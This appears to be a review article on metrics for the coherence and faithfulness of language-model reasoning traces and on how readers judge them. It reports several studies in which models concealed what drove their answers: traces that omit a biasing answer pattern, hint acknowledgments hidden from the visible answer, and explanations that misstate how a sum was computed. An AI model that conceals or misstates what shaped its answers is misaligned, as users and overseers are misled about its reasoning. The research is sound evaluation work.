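# Reasoning-consistency metrics and how users judge a model's reasoning

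## Reasoning metrics and readers' judgments

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before or alongside its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example. A user asks for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that it needs the third side, uses the Pythagorean theorem to get 13 cm, adds the three sides and answers 30 cm.

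Researchers score reasoning traces with metrics. Many of these are intrinsic, meaning that a program computes the score from the trace, the model's outputs or values inside the model, without a reader. Researchers may still check a metric using annotators, who label errors under instruction. A reader, by contrast, uses the trace to decide whether to accept the answer. It is far from obvious that readers are more confident when a trace scores high, or that they should be.

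### Why models write traces and products show them

Traces primarily help the model. Intermediate steps split a problem into smaller ones, which often improves accuracy. A user can ask for them ("think step by step"), but developers also train models to produce them. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) describes the training method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards chains of thought that end in correct answers. Such training typically includes no explicit supervision of reasoning quality, according to *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026). The traces can also grow very long. A small model that Du and colleagues studied wrote hundreds of steps per problem in its thinking mode, and sometimes more than a thousand.

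AI companies show traces in their products for other reasons. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made Claude's thinking visible, it argued that this would make answers easier for users to understand and check, and would let its own researchers look for contradictions between the model's thinking and what it tells the user. However, in the programming interface for Claude 5 and later models, Anthropic omits the thinking text by default, and developers can opt in to a summary.

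Reasoning traces that are useful for training a model can be hard for people to follow. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained four small models on several kinds of trace. Raw traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 gave the highest accuracy in three of the four. The researchers then showed 100 people one kind of trace each. Participants found the R1 traces hardest to follow, rating them 3.46 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.84 for traces that an algorithm had assembled from the relevant facts. The accuracy results show how well a trace trains another model, not how much it helps the model that wrote it, which limits the finding. They still give reason not to assume that a trace that is more useful to a model is also easier for people to follow.

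### Coherence, faithfulness and plausibility

A trace is coherent if its steps support the answer and do not contradict one another or the question. Anyone with the question and the trace can check this. A trace is faithful if it reflects what produced the model's answer. Plausibility is how convincing the trace looks to a human reader, so it can vary between readers. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defined faithfulness and plausibility in much the same way for explanations of language models in general.

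Barez and colleagues split faithfulness into four conditions. The steps must be causally relevant, so that replacing one with its negation would affect the answer. The answer must depend on the steps. In the triangle problem, this condition fails if someone puts the false sum "5 + 12 + 13 = 32" in the prompt and the model copies 32 into its last step without mentioning the source. The trace must be complete, disclosing every critical factor but not necessarily every internal computation. Finally, it should be sound, meaning that it follows the standards of correct reasoning. Barez and colleagues concede that this last condition is not strict, because a faithful trace of bad reasoning would contain that bad reasoning. Soundness is therefore closer to coherence than to faithfulness.

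These properties do not always occur together. Barez and colleagues recount an analysis of how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Researchers found something like a lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and near 60, alongside features that calculate the addition. When they asked how it had got the answer, the model produced an explanation of the schoolbook method of carrying digits. That explanation is coherent, and most people would find it plausible, but it omits the lookup. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, describe the reverse case, in which a student asks for the value of 5! and the model has memorised it. A faithful explanation would be that the model recalled the answer, but this is no use to the student, who needs to see 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1.

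A trace can be convincing, faithful or coherent without having the other two properties. Barez and colleagues describe a trace in which the model computes the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16 but later adds 13 to the other two sides. The trace is incoherent, and it is also unfaithful because following it literally would give 33. Yet a reader who skims down to the correct total may well find it convincing. Now suppose a model writes that its calculation gives option C, but that it picks B because the earlier answers were all B. If the earlier answers did drive the choice, the trace is faithful, but its only calculation supports a different answer and few readers would accept it. Finally, if a model copies its answer from a hint and then writes a valid proof in notation the reader cannot follow, the trace is coherent but neither faithful nor convincing.

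Plausibility and faithfulness may still be related. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) reports a positive correlation between plausibility and one measure of faithfulness. However, the sample was small, and the plausibility scores came from GPT-4o, not people.

The vocabulary is also unsettled, so two metrics with the same name may measure different things. *FACT-E* (2026) uses "faithfulness" for the logical links between steps and the correctness of their content, which is closer to coherence. *Evaluating Chain-of-Thought Reasoning through Reusability and Verifiability* (2026) counts a trace as coherent if it is a recognisable attempt at the question, even if it contains logical errors or wrong numbers.

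### One jacket, three traces

A small example makes the differences easier to hold on to. A jacket costs $80. It is 25% off, and a $10 coupon applies after the discount. What is the price? The answer is $50, and each of these traces ends there:

- **Complete:** 25% of $80 is $20, so the sale price is $60. The coupon takes off another $10. The jacket costs $50.
- **Omission:** 25% of $80 is $20, so the sale price is $60. The jacket costs $50.
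- **Contradiction:** 25% of $80 is $20, so the sale price is $55. The coupon takes $10 off the sale price of $60. The jacket costs $50.

The omission trace is borderline coherent. Its steps support $60, not $50, but the coupon is in the question, so a reader can subtract it without noticing that the trace skipped that step. The contradiction trace is plainly incoherent, and a reader who believed its first line would get $45.

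The wording of the complete trace does not show whether it is faithful, because the model may have recalled the answer to a familiar exercise and written the steps around it. The omission trace does not show whether the model performed the subtraction silently or never performed it. Only the contradiction trace contains a clue about faithfulness, since something other than its written steps must have brought the sale price back to $60.

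The $55 is an obvious target for a program that looks for conflicts between steps, but it is less clear how the program should treat the missing coupon. A program that deletes steps and checks whether the answer changes has a different problem, because many models could price the jacket without any trace. A reader may also have worked out the $50 before reading the trace. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* identifies flawed reasoning with a correct answer as the most critical case for a model that judges answers, and this case is probably hard for people too.

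### What researchers ask of readers

"What readers think of the trace" can mean at least four things, one of which is whether they understand it. Bhambri and colleagues asked participants whether they could follow each step without confusion. A shopper who read the contradiction trace quickly could say yes.

Error detection is a stricter test because the reader has to report correctly that a flawed trace contains an error. Reporting an error in the complete trace would be a false alarm. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), some participants examined the model's initial plan, others looked for key assumptions or repetition, and several checked steps against a web search or their own knowledge. A reader who correctly reports an error therefore may not have found it by following the reasoning.

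Self-reported trust is how willing readers say they are to rely on the model. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked people whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments, which concerns future cases as much as the trace they were shown. *State over Tokens* (2025) warns that text that mimics careful deliberation may produce unwarranted confidence of this kind.

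A reader relies on an answer by acting on it or adopting it. The shopper might notice the $55, give the system a low trust rating, and still take $50 to the till because she has checked the sum herself. Park and colleagues also asked how much participants agreed with the model's verdict, but they acknowledge that they did not measure reliance in consequential tasks.

Good reliance does not require faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in the input when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation, so they accept the answer more often when it is right and perform better. Their confidence becomes better calibrated to how often the model is right, even though they learn nothing about how it decides.

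### How the complaint arose

Jacovi and Goldberg wrote because researchers kept confusing an explanation's plausibility with its faithfulness to the model's real reasoning, which they thought was dangerous. For example, if a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes the accompanying explanation is the model's real reasoning, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind. They therefore proposed that evaluations of faithfulness should not involve human judgment of an explanation's quality, which they thought measures plausibility instead. People who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also wanted researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since every explanation simplifies and critics can always find a counterexample.

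Agarwal and colleagues applied the distinction to large language models' explanations of their own answers, including chains of thought. Their main addition is an account of why these explanations would be more plausible than faithful. Models learn from text that people wrote, and developers then tune them on human ratings, which favor responses that seem coherent. In their hypothetical example, a model predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy and cites white blood cell counts and serotonin levels. The physician accepts this explanation, but the prediction is based on the number of days since the last appointment. Because the example is hypothetical and the paper is a conceptual review, it does not establish how often this happens. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) provides some evidence that it does happen. It reports explanations that hid the influence of social bias and others that misrepresented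 which medical evidence had affected the answer. Agarwal and colleagues do not call for faithfulness in every case; they think the physician needs it, but that plausibility is more useful to the student in the factorial example.

Park and colleagues ran an experiment on how readers respond to flawed explanations of moral judgments. In introducing it, they complained that existing metrics "remain largely intrinsic, detached from how users perceive such reasoning". That description is fair, but the metrics they cite are a mixed group, including some that score text and tests that intervene on the model. They define faithfulness as whether the reasoning chain reliably supports the output, which is nearer to coherence. They also credit Agarwal and colleagues with measuring the consistency of explanations, which that review does not do.

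### Two readings of the gap

The detachment that Park and colleagues describe could mean that the metrics do not measure what they were designed to measure. This would be the case if a coherence metric did not flag the $55 in the contradiction trace, or if a faithfulness metric gave a high score to steps that played no part in the answer. Researchers would then need a better metric, and asking more readers how much they trust the trace would not help. Researchers can instead plant errors at known locations, or change the model's steps and observe the effect, and revise the metric until its scores track the difference.

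Alternatively, the metrics may work as intended but measure something readers were never judging. This follows from Jacovi and Goldberg, since if human judgment measures plausibility, there is no reason to expect a faithfulness score to match it. The mistake would be using the score to predict what readers will think. The remedy in this case is to study readers directly, with a separate measure for each thing they might be doing, and perhaps to change what the product shows them.

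Which reading is right depends on the metric. Jacovi and Goldberg's argument is strong for faithfulness, though they slightly overstate it. Barez and colleagues note that a silent correction, like the one from 16 to 13, can be spotted from the text alone, so readers can sometimes tell that a trace is unfaithful, even if they can never confirm from the text that it is faithful. The argument is much weaker for coherence, which is a property of the text itself. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026), for example, proposes a metric that checks for contradictions between steps and explicitly does not assume that the trace is faithful. If attentive readers keep finding contradictions that such a metric misses, the metric is probably at fault. But if the readers only said how much they trusted the model, their disagreement with the metric is not evidence against the metric.

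If researchers adjusted a faithfulness metric until it matched readers' ratings, it would measure plausibility instead, and they would repeat in evaluation the bias that Agarwal and colleagues see in training. It would be no better to excuse a coherence metric that overlooks the $55 on the grounds that shoppers only care about the price.

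## Metrics that score the text of the reasoning

Most coherence metrics are computed by splitting the trace into steps, scoring each step or pair of steps, and combining the scores into one number. Choices in this procedure that look like technical details can determine which errors the metric can detect. For example, whether a metric catches the $55 in the contradiction trace depends on which sentences it compares and how it combines the scores.

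### Comparing pairs of steps

The splitting is often crude. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* splits the trace at full stops, and *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024) splits it at line breaks.

Many metrics then use a natural language inference (NLI) model to compare the steps. An NLI model is a classifier that takes two short texts and estimates the probabilities that the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Given "The jacket's sale price is $60" as the first text, a good NLI model would label "The jacket is on sale" as entailment, "The jacket's sale price is $55" as contradiction, and "The jacket is blue" as neutral.

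Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, used an NLI model in a suite of 18 metrics. One of them, self-consistency, needs only the trace as input. For a trace with steps h₁ to hₙ, the formula is:

**self-consistency = 1 − max p(hᵢ contradicts hⱼ), over all pairs of steps with j < i**

The score runs from 0 to 1. Because the formula uses only the worst pair, one glaring contradiction pushes the score close to 0 however good the other steps are. (Other researchers use "self-consistency" for agreement among repeated answers, which is a different measurement.)

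The table applies the formula to the three jacket traces, treating each sentence as a step. The probabilities are invented.

| Trace | First sentence and coupon sentence | First and last sentences | Coupon sentence and last sentence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| Omission | no coupon sentence | 0.12 | no coupon sentence | 0.88 |
| Contradiction | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

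The metric correctly penalizes the contradiction trace, where $55 and $60 cannot both be the sale price. But the omission trace scores as well as the complete one, and it would score no worse whatever the probabilities were, because its only pair of sentences also occurs in the complete trace. Deleting a step removes pairs from the comparison and adds none, so the highest contradiction probability cannot rise. Leaving out a step therefore never lowers a trace's score and may raise it.

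Comparing the trace with the question does not help much either. A second ROSCOE score applies the same formula to pairs of one step and one sentence from the question. The omission trace omits the coupon, so none of its steps conflict with the question's information about it.

### Looking for what is missing

ROSCOE includes a score for missing steps, but it needs a reference solution. A program turns each step into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the closest match in the trace for each reference step, and reports the worst of these matches. With the complete trace as the reference, the coupon sentence would have no good match in the omission trace, so the score would drop. This works for benchmark problems that someone has already solved, but not for a shopper who asks a model for a price, because she has no reference solution.

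Another ROSCOE score, informativeness, needs no reference. It measures how closely each sentence of the question matches something in the trace, and how closely each step matches something in the question. The forgotten coupon would lower the score, but because the score is an average, one forgotten detail in a long question would barely change it. ROSCOE also has a "faithfulness" score, built from the same kind of similarity, that measures whether the steps stay close to the question. It doesn't show what produced the model's answer.

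Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *ReCEval*, wanted a metric that would reward a step for contributing something. Their program first splits each step into claims and sorts them into premises and a conclusion. In the contradiction trace, "25% of $80 is $20" is a premise and "the sale price is $55" is the conclusion. The program then computes three kinds of score:

- **Correctness within a step** is the probability that the premises entail the conclusion. The $55 should score badly here, before the $60 has even appeared. But an NLI model may not accept that $60 follows either, since that takes a subtraction the sentence leaves unstated. Prasad and colleagues therefore offer a looser version, which measures how much easier the premises make it for a language model to generate the conclusion.
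- **Correctness across steps** is one minus the highest probability that the conclusion contradicts the question or an earlier conclusion.
- **Informativeness** is the rise in the log probability of the model's answer when the step joins the steps before it. Suppose the coupon sentence raises the probability of "$50" from 0.2 to 0.8. Its gain is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. A sentence that repeated it would leave the probability at 0.8 and gain nothing.

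ReCEval scores a whole trace by its lowest-scoring step, so it is good at spotting padding, but it does not detect the missing coupon. The across-step score penalises contradiction, not lack of support, and the last sentence of the omission trace has no premises of its own to test. Informativeness misses the omission because the complete trace spreads the final rise in probability over two sentences, while the omission trace has roughly the same rise in one, so its weakest step need not be any weaker. The gain is also measured for the answer the model gave, right or wrong, so a trace that leads smoothly to the wrong price can score as very informative.

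### Short answers and long traces

The step-contradiction score in *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* is simpler. It compares each sentence in a response only with the next one. A pair counts as contradictory if the NLI model's most likely label for it is contradiction. A response's score is one minus the share of contradictory pairs, and the evaluated model's score is the average over its responses to a set of questions. The complete and omission traces would each get 1.0, and the contradiction trace would get 0.5 because one of its two pairs conflicts.

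A response consisting only of "The jacket costs $50" would also get 1.0. A single sentence has no pairs to compare, so the researchers assign it a perfect score by convention. They warn that such a response may avoid reasoning entirely, and that a high score shows only that the metric detected no local contradiction. They suggest that a future version should adjust for the depth of the reasoning.

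Of the seven models they tested, Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, had the highest coherence score (0.860) and the lowest accuracy (0.426). On one set of yes/no questions, it scored 0.974 for coherence but got 52% of the answers right, about the same as guessing. Across 28 combinations of model and benchmark, the correlation between coherence and accuracy was −0.083 (95% confidence interval −0.435 to 0.291).

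The researchers take this lack of correlation as preliminary evidence that the score adds information beyond accuracy. That may be right, but random noise would not correlate with accuracy either. Comparing the score with human labels of contradictions could distinguish these possibilities, but the paper reports no such labels for this score. Its two annotators checked only that reworded questions kept their meaning, which matters for a different metric.

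Comparing only neighbouring sentences also makes the score depend on where the conflicting sentences appear. If the contradiction trace had an unrelated sentence between the $55 and the $60, the score would miss the conflict. ROSCOE's formula would still detect it because it compares every pair of sentences.

Comparing every pair of steps can produce false contradictions in long traces. A trace of 300 steps, an ordinary length for the reasoning model that Du and colleagues studied, has 44,850 pairs. If the NLI model wrongly flagged a clear contradiction in one pair in 10,000, the trace would have four or five false contradictions on average, and just one is enough to give it a terrible score. Averaging over neighbouring steps can instead hide a real contradiction, because one among 299 pairs would lower the score by only about 0.003. Long traces also contain corrections, where the model withdraws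 an earlier step. An NLI model would probably label the two versions a contradiction, even though the correction improved the reasoning. These problems were less pressing in 2022, when Golovneva and colleagues mostly scored short explanations that GPT-3 had written from a few examples.

### Asking a language model to judge

A language model that reads the whole trace can, in principle, tell a correction from a mistake. Santano (2026), in *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, built a scanner on this idea for transcripts of AI safety evaluations, which are tests for behaviour such as deception or power-seeking. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, receives the question, the trace and the answer. Its instructions say that hedging and weighing several options are normal. It decides whether the answer follows from the reasoning, gives a confidence rating and a short justification, and assigns any inconsistency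 to one of six categories:

- **Absent reasoning:** the text restates the question or otherwise does not engage with it.
- **Contradictory reasoning:** the text argues for incompatible conclusions before the answer.
- **Apparent confusion:** the text builds towards no conclusion, though it does not plainly contradict itself.
- **Reasoning reversal:** the reasoning reaches one conclusion and the answer commits to another.
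- **Reasoning abandonment:** the reasoning raises specific considerations that the answer ignores.
- **Perfunctory reasoning:** the reasoning is too thin to have plausibly produced the answer.

The judge tries the categories in this order and stops at the first that fits. Of these methods, only this one has an obvious place for the omission trace when there is no reference solution. That trace's reasoning gets as far as $60, but its answer is $50, which looks like a reversal. The contradiction trace belongs under contradictory reasoning.

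To test the scanner, Santano assembled 60 labelled transcripts, creating most of the flawed ones by editing real transcripts. When the judge reported an inconsistency, it was right 96% of the time, and it found 71% of the inconsistent cases. But it did not correctly label any of the five transcripts with contradictory reasoning, though it could still have flagged some of them under another category. Santano suggests that contradiction may be a matter of degree, or that the edits were too subtle. The result is still poor, because a simple pairwise comparison is designed to catch contradictions. With the same instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 found 63% of cases and DeepSeek V4 Flash found 39%, so the choice of judge also matters.

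Santano then ran the scanner on unedited transcripts, and it flagged between 0% and 26% of them, depending on the model and the test. The highest rate came from Gemini 3.1 Pro on multiple-choice questions about which stage of a model's development a text came from, and most of those transcripts were flagged for perfunctory reasoning. However, Google supplies only a summary of Gemini's reasoning, so the scanner may have flagged thin summaries of fuller reasoning. One flagged DeepSeek transcript contained no reasoning text. High rates of absent or perfunctory reasoning may therefore partly reflect missing or summarised text rather than how the model reasoned.

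### Deductive consistency

Pandey, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *DEDUCE*, check the values in the reasoning steps rather than the wording. They start with a school mathematics problem and have a language model write its solution twice, once as a template in words and once as Python code. They keep the problem if both versions give the same value at every step. They then change the numbers, so that a model cannot simply recall a memorised solution, and run the code to find the new correct values.

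The model under test is given the new problem and the first few correct steps, and continues from there. Deductive consistency is the share of problems in which the continuation contains the correct value a given number of steps later. The researchers vary how many steps they supply and how far ahead they check, so they can separate trouble with absorbing information from trouble with drawing conclusions. They found that the main weakness was in drawing conclusions. Supplying more steps made little difference, but consistency fell by 15–30% as the distance increased from one step to five. This weakness did not show on the original problems, where all the models were close to 100% accurate.

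The result describes a model's performance over many problems, so a reader cannot use it to judge whether a particular trace is sound. The method also needs a reference solution, and it gives a lower score to a valid solution with different intermediate values. Pandey and colleagues report a separate coverage figure to show how much the reference and the model's solution overlap.

Checking values can also miss flaws in the reasoning. The correct values for the jacket are a $20 discount, a $60 sale price and a $50 final price. The omission trace contains all three, so it would pass. The contradiction trace also contains all three, including $60 in its second sentence, but its score would depend on whether the extraction program recorded $55 or $60 as the sale price.

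### Validation against error labels

Researchers usually validate these metrics by planting errors in good solutions and checking whether the score drops, or by asking annotators to label errors in traces that models wrote. Golovneva and colleagues did both, recruiting five expert annotators for the labeling because they judged the task too demanding for crowd workers. The annotators saw each problem with its trace already divided into steps. They rated the trace as a whole, including its overall quality, and marked errors in individual steps. The nine types of error included contradictions, missing steps, repetition and bad arithmetic. The labels cover 965 traces from five datasets.

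Golovneva and colleagues compared scores with labels using Somers' D. Somers' D is calculated over every pairing of a flawed trace with a sound one. It is the share of pairs in which the metric ranks the sound trace higher, minus the share in which it ranks the flawed trace higher. Random ranking gives 0 and perfect ranking gives 1.

The correlations between ROSCOE's NLI-based scores and the annotators' labels ranged from 0.345 for school mathematics to 0.584 for questions about a paragraph of text. If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.345 means that the score ranks about two pairs in three correctly. These figures overstate the scores' usual performance, because each is the highest correlation for any type of error in that dataset. The best result for a contradiction score may be for an error other than contradiction.

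The same scores varied more on planted errors, reaching 0.917 on a set of science explanations but only 0.331 on competition mathematics, where many of the planted errors were shuffled numbers or changed operations. NLI models seem to handle conflicts between statements better than arithmetic, so these scores may miss an error like the $55.

Prasad and colleagues reused the ROSCOE labels for two of the datasets. With planted errors, ReCEval's correlation for hallucinated content was 0.89, compared with 0.62 for the best earlier metric. Its correlation with the annotators' ratings of overall quality was 0.36 on school mathematics and 0.22 on the questions about paragraphs, improvements from 0.28 and 0.19. The datasets differ, so the drop from 0.89 does not come only from replacing planted errors with human ratings. Still, the results show that a metric can score high on planted errors and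 correlate only weakly with human ratings.

*General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* tested a language model as the judge. The researchers used Falcon-40B, an open model of the time, both to write traces and to check each step for relevance, correct arithmetic and logical consistency with the steps before it. Eight annotators then labeled steps on the same three criteria and on overall correctness. All the correlations between the model's and the annotators' judgments were positive and statistically significant, but the researchers call them small for relevance and logical consistency.

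The correlation may be weak partly because the annotators disagreed with one another. Their agreement varied widely, even on whether the arithmetic was right. The researchers had noticed this in a pilot and clarified their guidelines, but the variation remained, and they suspect that people reason in different styles. If so, no metric could match all the annotators, and inconsistent labels partly explain the weak correlation. The three criteria seem well chosen, since they covered all but 2% of the errors that annotators marked.

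Weak correlations can still be useful to a developer. The verifiers' main purpose was to pick the best of 40 traces for each problem, and in a simulation of this selection, a verifier with a correlation of 0.1 raised the success rate from 19% to 23%. The real logical consistency check, used alone, raised accuracy on school mathematics from 29% to 34%, but lowered it on a coin-flipping task from 59% to 49%. A small improvement in each choice adds up over thousands of problems, but it is much less useful to a person who has one trace and wants to know whether to believe it.

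The scores would also be hard for that person to interpret. Golovneva and colleagues found that the same number can mean different things in different datasets. A cutoff of about 0.95 separated traces with repeated steps from unaltered ones in one dataset, but in another it would have flagged nearly every trace, including the unaltered ones. In a product, a "coherence: 0.9" label could therefore be a good sign for a shopping question and a bad sign for a science question.

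### Why error labels do not measure trust

Even if a metric matched the annotators perfectly, readers might not trust high-scoring traces more. Suppose 50 of 100 traces are flawed and a metric scores every flawed trace below every sound one, which gives it a Somers' D of 1. If readers look mainly at the final price and trust 40 of the 50 traces in each group, the metric's correlation with their trust could be zero. A grammar score could predict readers' trust but be poor at finding errors if readers mistook fluent writing for sound reasoning.

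This is a real possibility because the annotators' task differed greatly from a reader's. The annotators had a list of possible errors and a trace divided into steps, and they were told to examine each step. In the verifier study, they could also decline to judge a step if they lacked the expertise. A shopper has no list and may not read every step. An annotator with "missing step" on the form has a reason to look for the coupon, but the annotations don't show whether readers would notice an omission without that prompt.

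The ratings of overall quality are closer to a reader's view because they record a general impression. But they are still experts' opinions of the reasoning, not decisions about whether to accept the answer. If the annotators had also said whether they would act on each answer, researchers could have used the same traces to measure how often the two judgments differed.

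## Metrics that test whether the model used its stated reasoning

A program can compute a coherence score from the text alone, but researchers have to run the model again to test faithfulness. They change something, such as a step in the trace or a word in the question, and see how the model responds. For example, they could replace the $60 in the complete jacket trace with $55 and let the model continue. If it answers $45, it is using the written steps. If it still answers $50, it either didn't use the steps or corrected the error.

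### Editing the trace

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces four tests that edit the trace. It applies them to a 175-billion-parameter model that answered multiple-choice questions from eight benchmarks after writing traces averaging about four sentences.

In the truncation test, researchers cut the trace after each sentence and ask the model for an answer. If the answer matches the one the model gave after the full trace, the remaining sentences did not change it, and the model may have settled on it before writing them. Lanham and colleagues call this post-hoc reasoning.

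Another test for post-hoc reasoning is to plant a mistake in the trace. A second model rewrites one sentence so that it contains an error, and the model under test continues from there. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, and the model had to find the share of the population that own at least four. The original trace multiplied the two figures and got 7.2%, which is correct. When the planted sentence changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and picked 4.67%. It was clearly following the trace, because it calculated with the planted figure.

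The paraphrasing test checks whether a model encodes useful information in its punctuation or choice of words. Another model rewords the beginning of the trace without seeing the question, so it cannot add the answer, and the model under test writes the rest. Accuracy barely changed, so the exact wording probably did not matter. The filler test replaces the trace with rows of dots to check whether the model benefits only from the extra computation that a longer text allows. The dots did not raise accuracy.

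One way to score the truncation test is to average, across the truncation points, the share of cases in which the model does not yet give its final answer. Suppose a model gives its final answer in 40% of cases with no trace, 55% with a quarter of it, 80% with half and 95% with three quarters. The remaining shares are 60%, 45%, 20% and 5%, so the score is 32.5%. A higher score means the answer depended on more of the trace.

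Lanham and colleagues use the area above the curve instead of this simple mean. If straight lines connect the four points and then the complete trace, where nothing is undecided, the area is 0.25. They also calculate the area separately for traces of each length and weight it by how common that length is. If four-sentence traces scored 0.25 and made up 60% of the sample, and six-sentence traces scored 0.40 and made up the other 40%, the overall score would be 0.31.

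Lanham and colleagues' truncation scores ranged from 0.44 for algebra problems to 0.02 for easy school science questions. The low score is hard to interpret because the model got 96% of the science questions right without a trace, so it rarely needed one. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, object that when traces barely improve accuracy, these tests cannot distinguish a model that is faithful to its trace from one that is faithful to the question. Lanham and colleagues themselves caution that a post-hoc trace may still be faithful, that no single test is conclusive, and that they cannot tell how much weight each test deserves without independent knowledge of the model's reasoning.

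These scores describe a model's behaviour on a whole dataset, but a reader sees only one trace. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) adapts the tests to single traces. In its filler test, if replacing everything after some step with filler leaves the answer unchanged, the reasoning after that step counts as unfaithful. This seems too strict when a model finishes by checking its arithmetic, since the check doesn't change the answer if the arithmetic is right.

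The mistake test has a similar problem with newer reasoning models, which often correct themselves. A model that reads the planted $55, recalculates and answers $50 has used its trace well, but its unchanged answer would count as a sign of post-hoc reasoning.

### Planting a hint

Editing a trace can show that its steps influenced the answer, but not that the trace left out other influences. Researchers look for such omissions with hint tests, in which they add a known influence.

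Suppose the jacket question offers $45, $50 and $60 as options, and the model picks $50. The researchers ask again, adding "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is $60." If the model switches to $60, they check whether the trace mentions the professor. A trace that leaves out the coupon and arrives at $60 without mentioning the professor would fail. The score is the share of switched answers whose traces mention the hint.

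Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test prominent in 2023. Barez and colleagues recount that Turpin's team arranged the options in the example questions so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked B on the next question too, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. The models never mentioned the pattern in their traces and argued in detail for the wrong answers. Chen and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models with hints. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier cases in which reasoning models used a hint but denied that the question contained one.

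For reasoning models, the result depends heavily on which text the researchers check. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 open-weight models. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its thinking text but not in the visible answer. In 11.8%, it acknowledged the hint in neither. A product that hides the thinking text would therefore hide most of these acknowledgments from its users. *Lie to Me* (2026) found a gap in the same direction using keyword matching, which is a rough method. It also quotes 39% as the earlier figure for both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, so the 25% figure needs some caution.

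A model can fail a hint test without concealing anything. Parcalabescu and Frank point out that a model may not recognise the pattern that biased it, and then it can't be expected to report it. This is more plausible when the hint is a run of B answers than when it is a professor's opinion.

### Does the explanation mention what mattered?

The counterfactual test, which Atanasova and colleagues introduced in 2023, inserts an ordinary word into the question, rather than a hint designed to push the model towards a particular answer. If the answer changes and the new explanation does not mention the word, the explanation is unfaithful.

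In one example, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct is given a text about an older man sweeping the ground while another person enters a building, and has to say whether it follows that the man is outdoors. It first assigned 99.8% probability to "neutral", explaining that he could be sweeping inside. When researchers changed "the building" to "the greyish building", it assigned 93.8% to "entailment" and explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors. The new explanation does not mention "greyish", a word one would not expect to matter.

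*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model could get a perfect score on this test by repeating the whole question as its explanation, since that would mention every word that mattered. The test also ignores the size of the effect. A shift in an answer's probability from 49% to 51% can change the model's answer and count, while a shift from 1% to 49% may not.

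They therefore proposed the correlational counterfactual test (CCT). They measure the effect of each insertion by the total variation distance between the model's probabilities for the possible answers before (P) and after (Q):

**TVD = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|, summed over the possible answers x**

The CCT is the correlation between this distance and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word (1 if it does, 0 if not). It runs from −1 to 1, and a model does not raise its score by repeating every question. On a set of common-sense questions, Llama 2 models did better on the original test than they did on the other two datasets, but their CCT scores were only 0.04 to 0.08. Their long explanations repeated much of the question, so a mention gave almost no information about which words had mattered.

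The CCT needs the model's probabilities, which companies do not always provide. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, which was presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, replaced the distance with a simple yes or no for whether the top answer changed. The resulting phi-CCT is the correlation between two yes/no variables. Suppose researchers insert 100 words, 10 of which change the answer, and the explanations mention 6 of those 10 and 18 of the other 90:

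**phi-CCT = (6 × 72 − 4 × 18) / √(10 × 90 × 24 × 76) ≈ 0.28**

The phi-CCT loses little by ignoring the probabilities. It accounted for 92% of the variance in the CCT across the tested combinations of model, dataset and prompt, whereas the original counterfactual test accounted for 9%.

Both correlations are flawed because they depend on how many of the inserted words change the answer. If 50 of the 100 words had changed the answer and the explanations had mentioned the same proportions as before (60% and 20%), the phi-CCT would have been 0.41, although the explanations were no better at picking out the words that mattered. On one dataset, only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen's answer. When such insertions are this rare, the score falls mainly because of needless mentions, so asking a model to be concise makes it look more faithful. Siegel and colleagues therefore proposed F-AUROC, which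 uses explanations of several lengths and measures how well mentions distinguish words that mattered from words that didn't across all of them. This score does not depend on the proportion of words that mattered.

None of these metrics checks what the explanation says about a word, so an illogical explanation can score well if it mentions the right words. Siegel and colleagues warn that a model trained on the phi-CCT might learn to mention only adjectives and adverbs, the kinds of word the researchers insert.

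### Comparing the inputs behind the answer and the explanation

Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, estimates how much each part of the question contributed to the answer and to the explanation, and compares the two. They argue that the contributions should be similar if the explanation is faithful. CC-SHAP does not edit the question to provoke a new answer.

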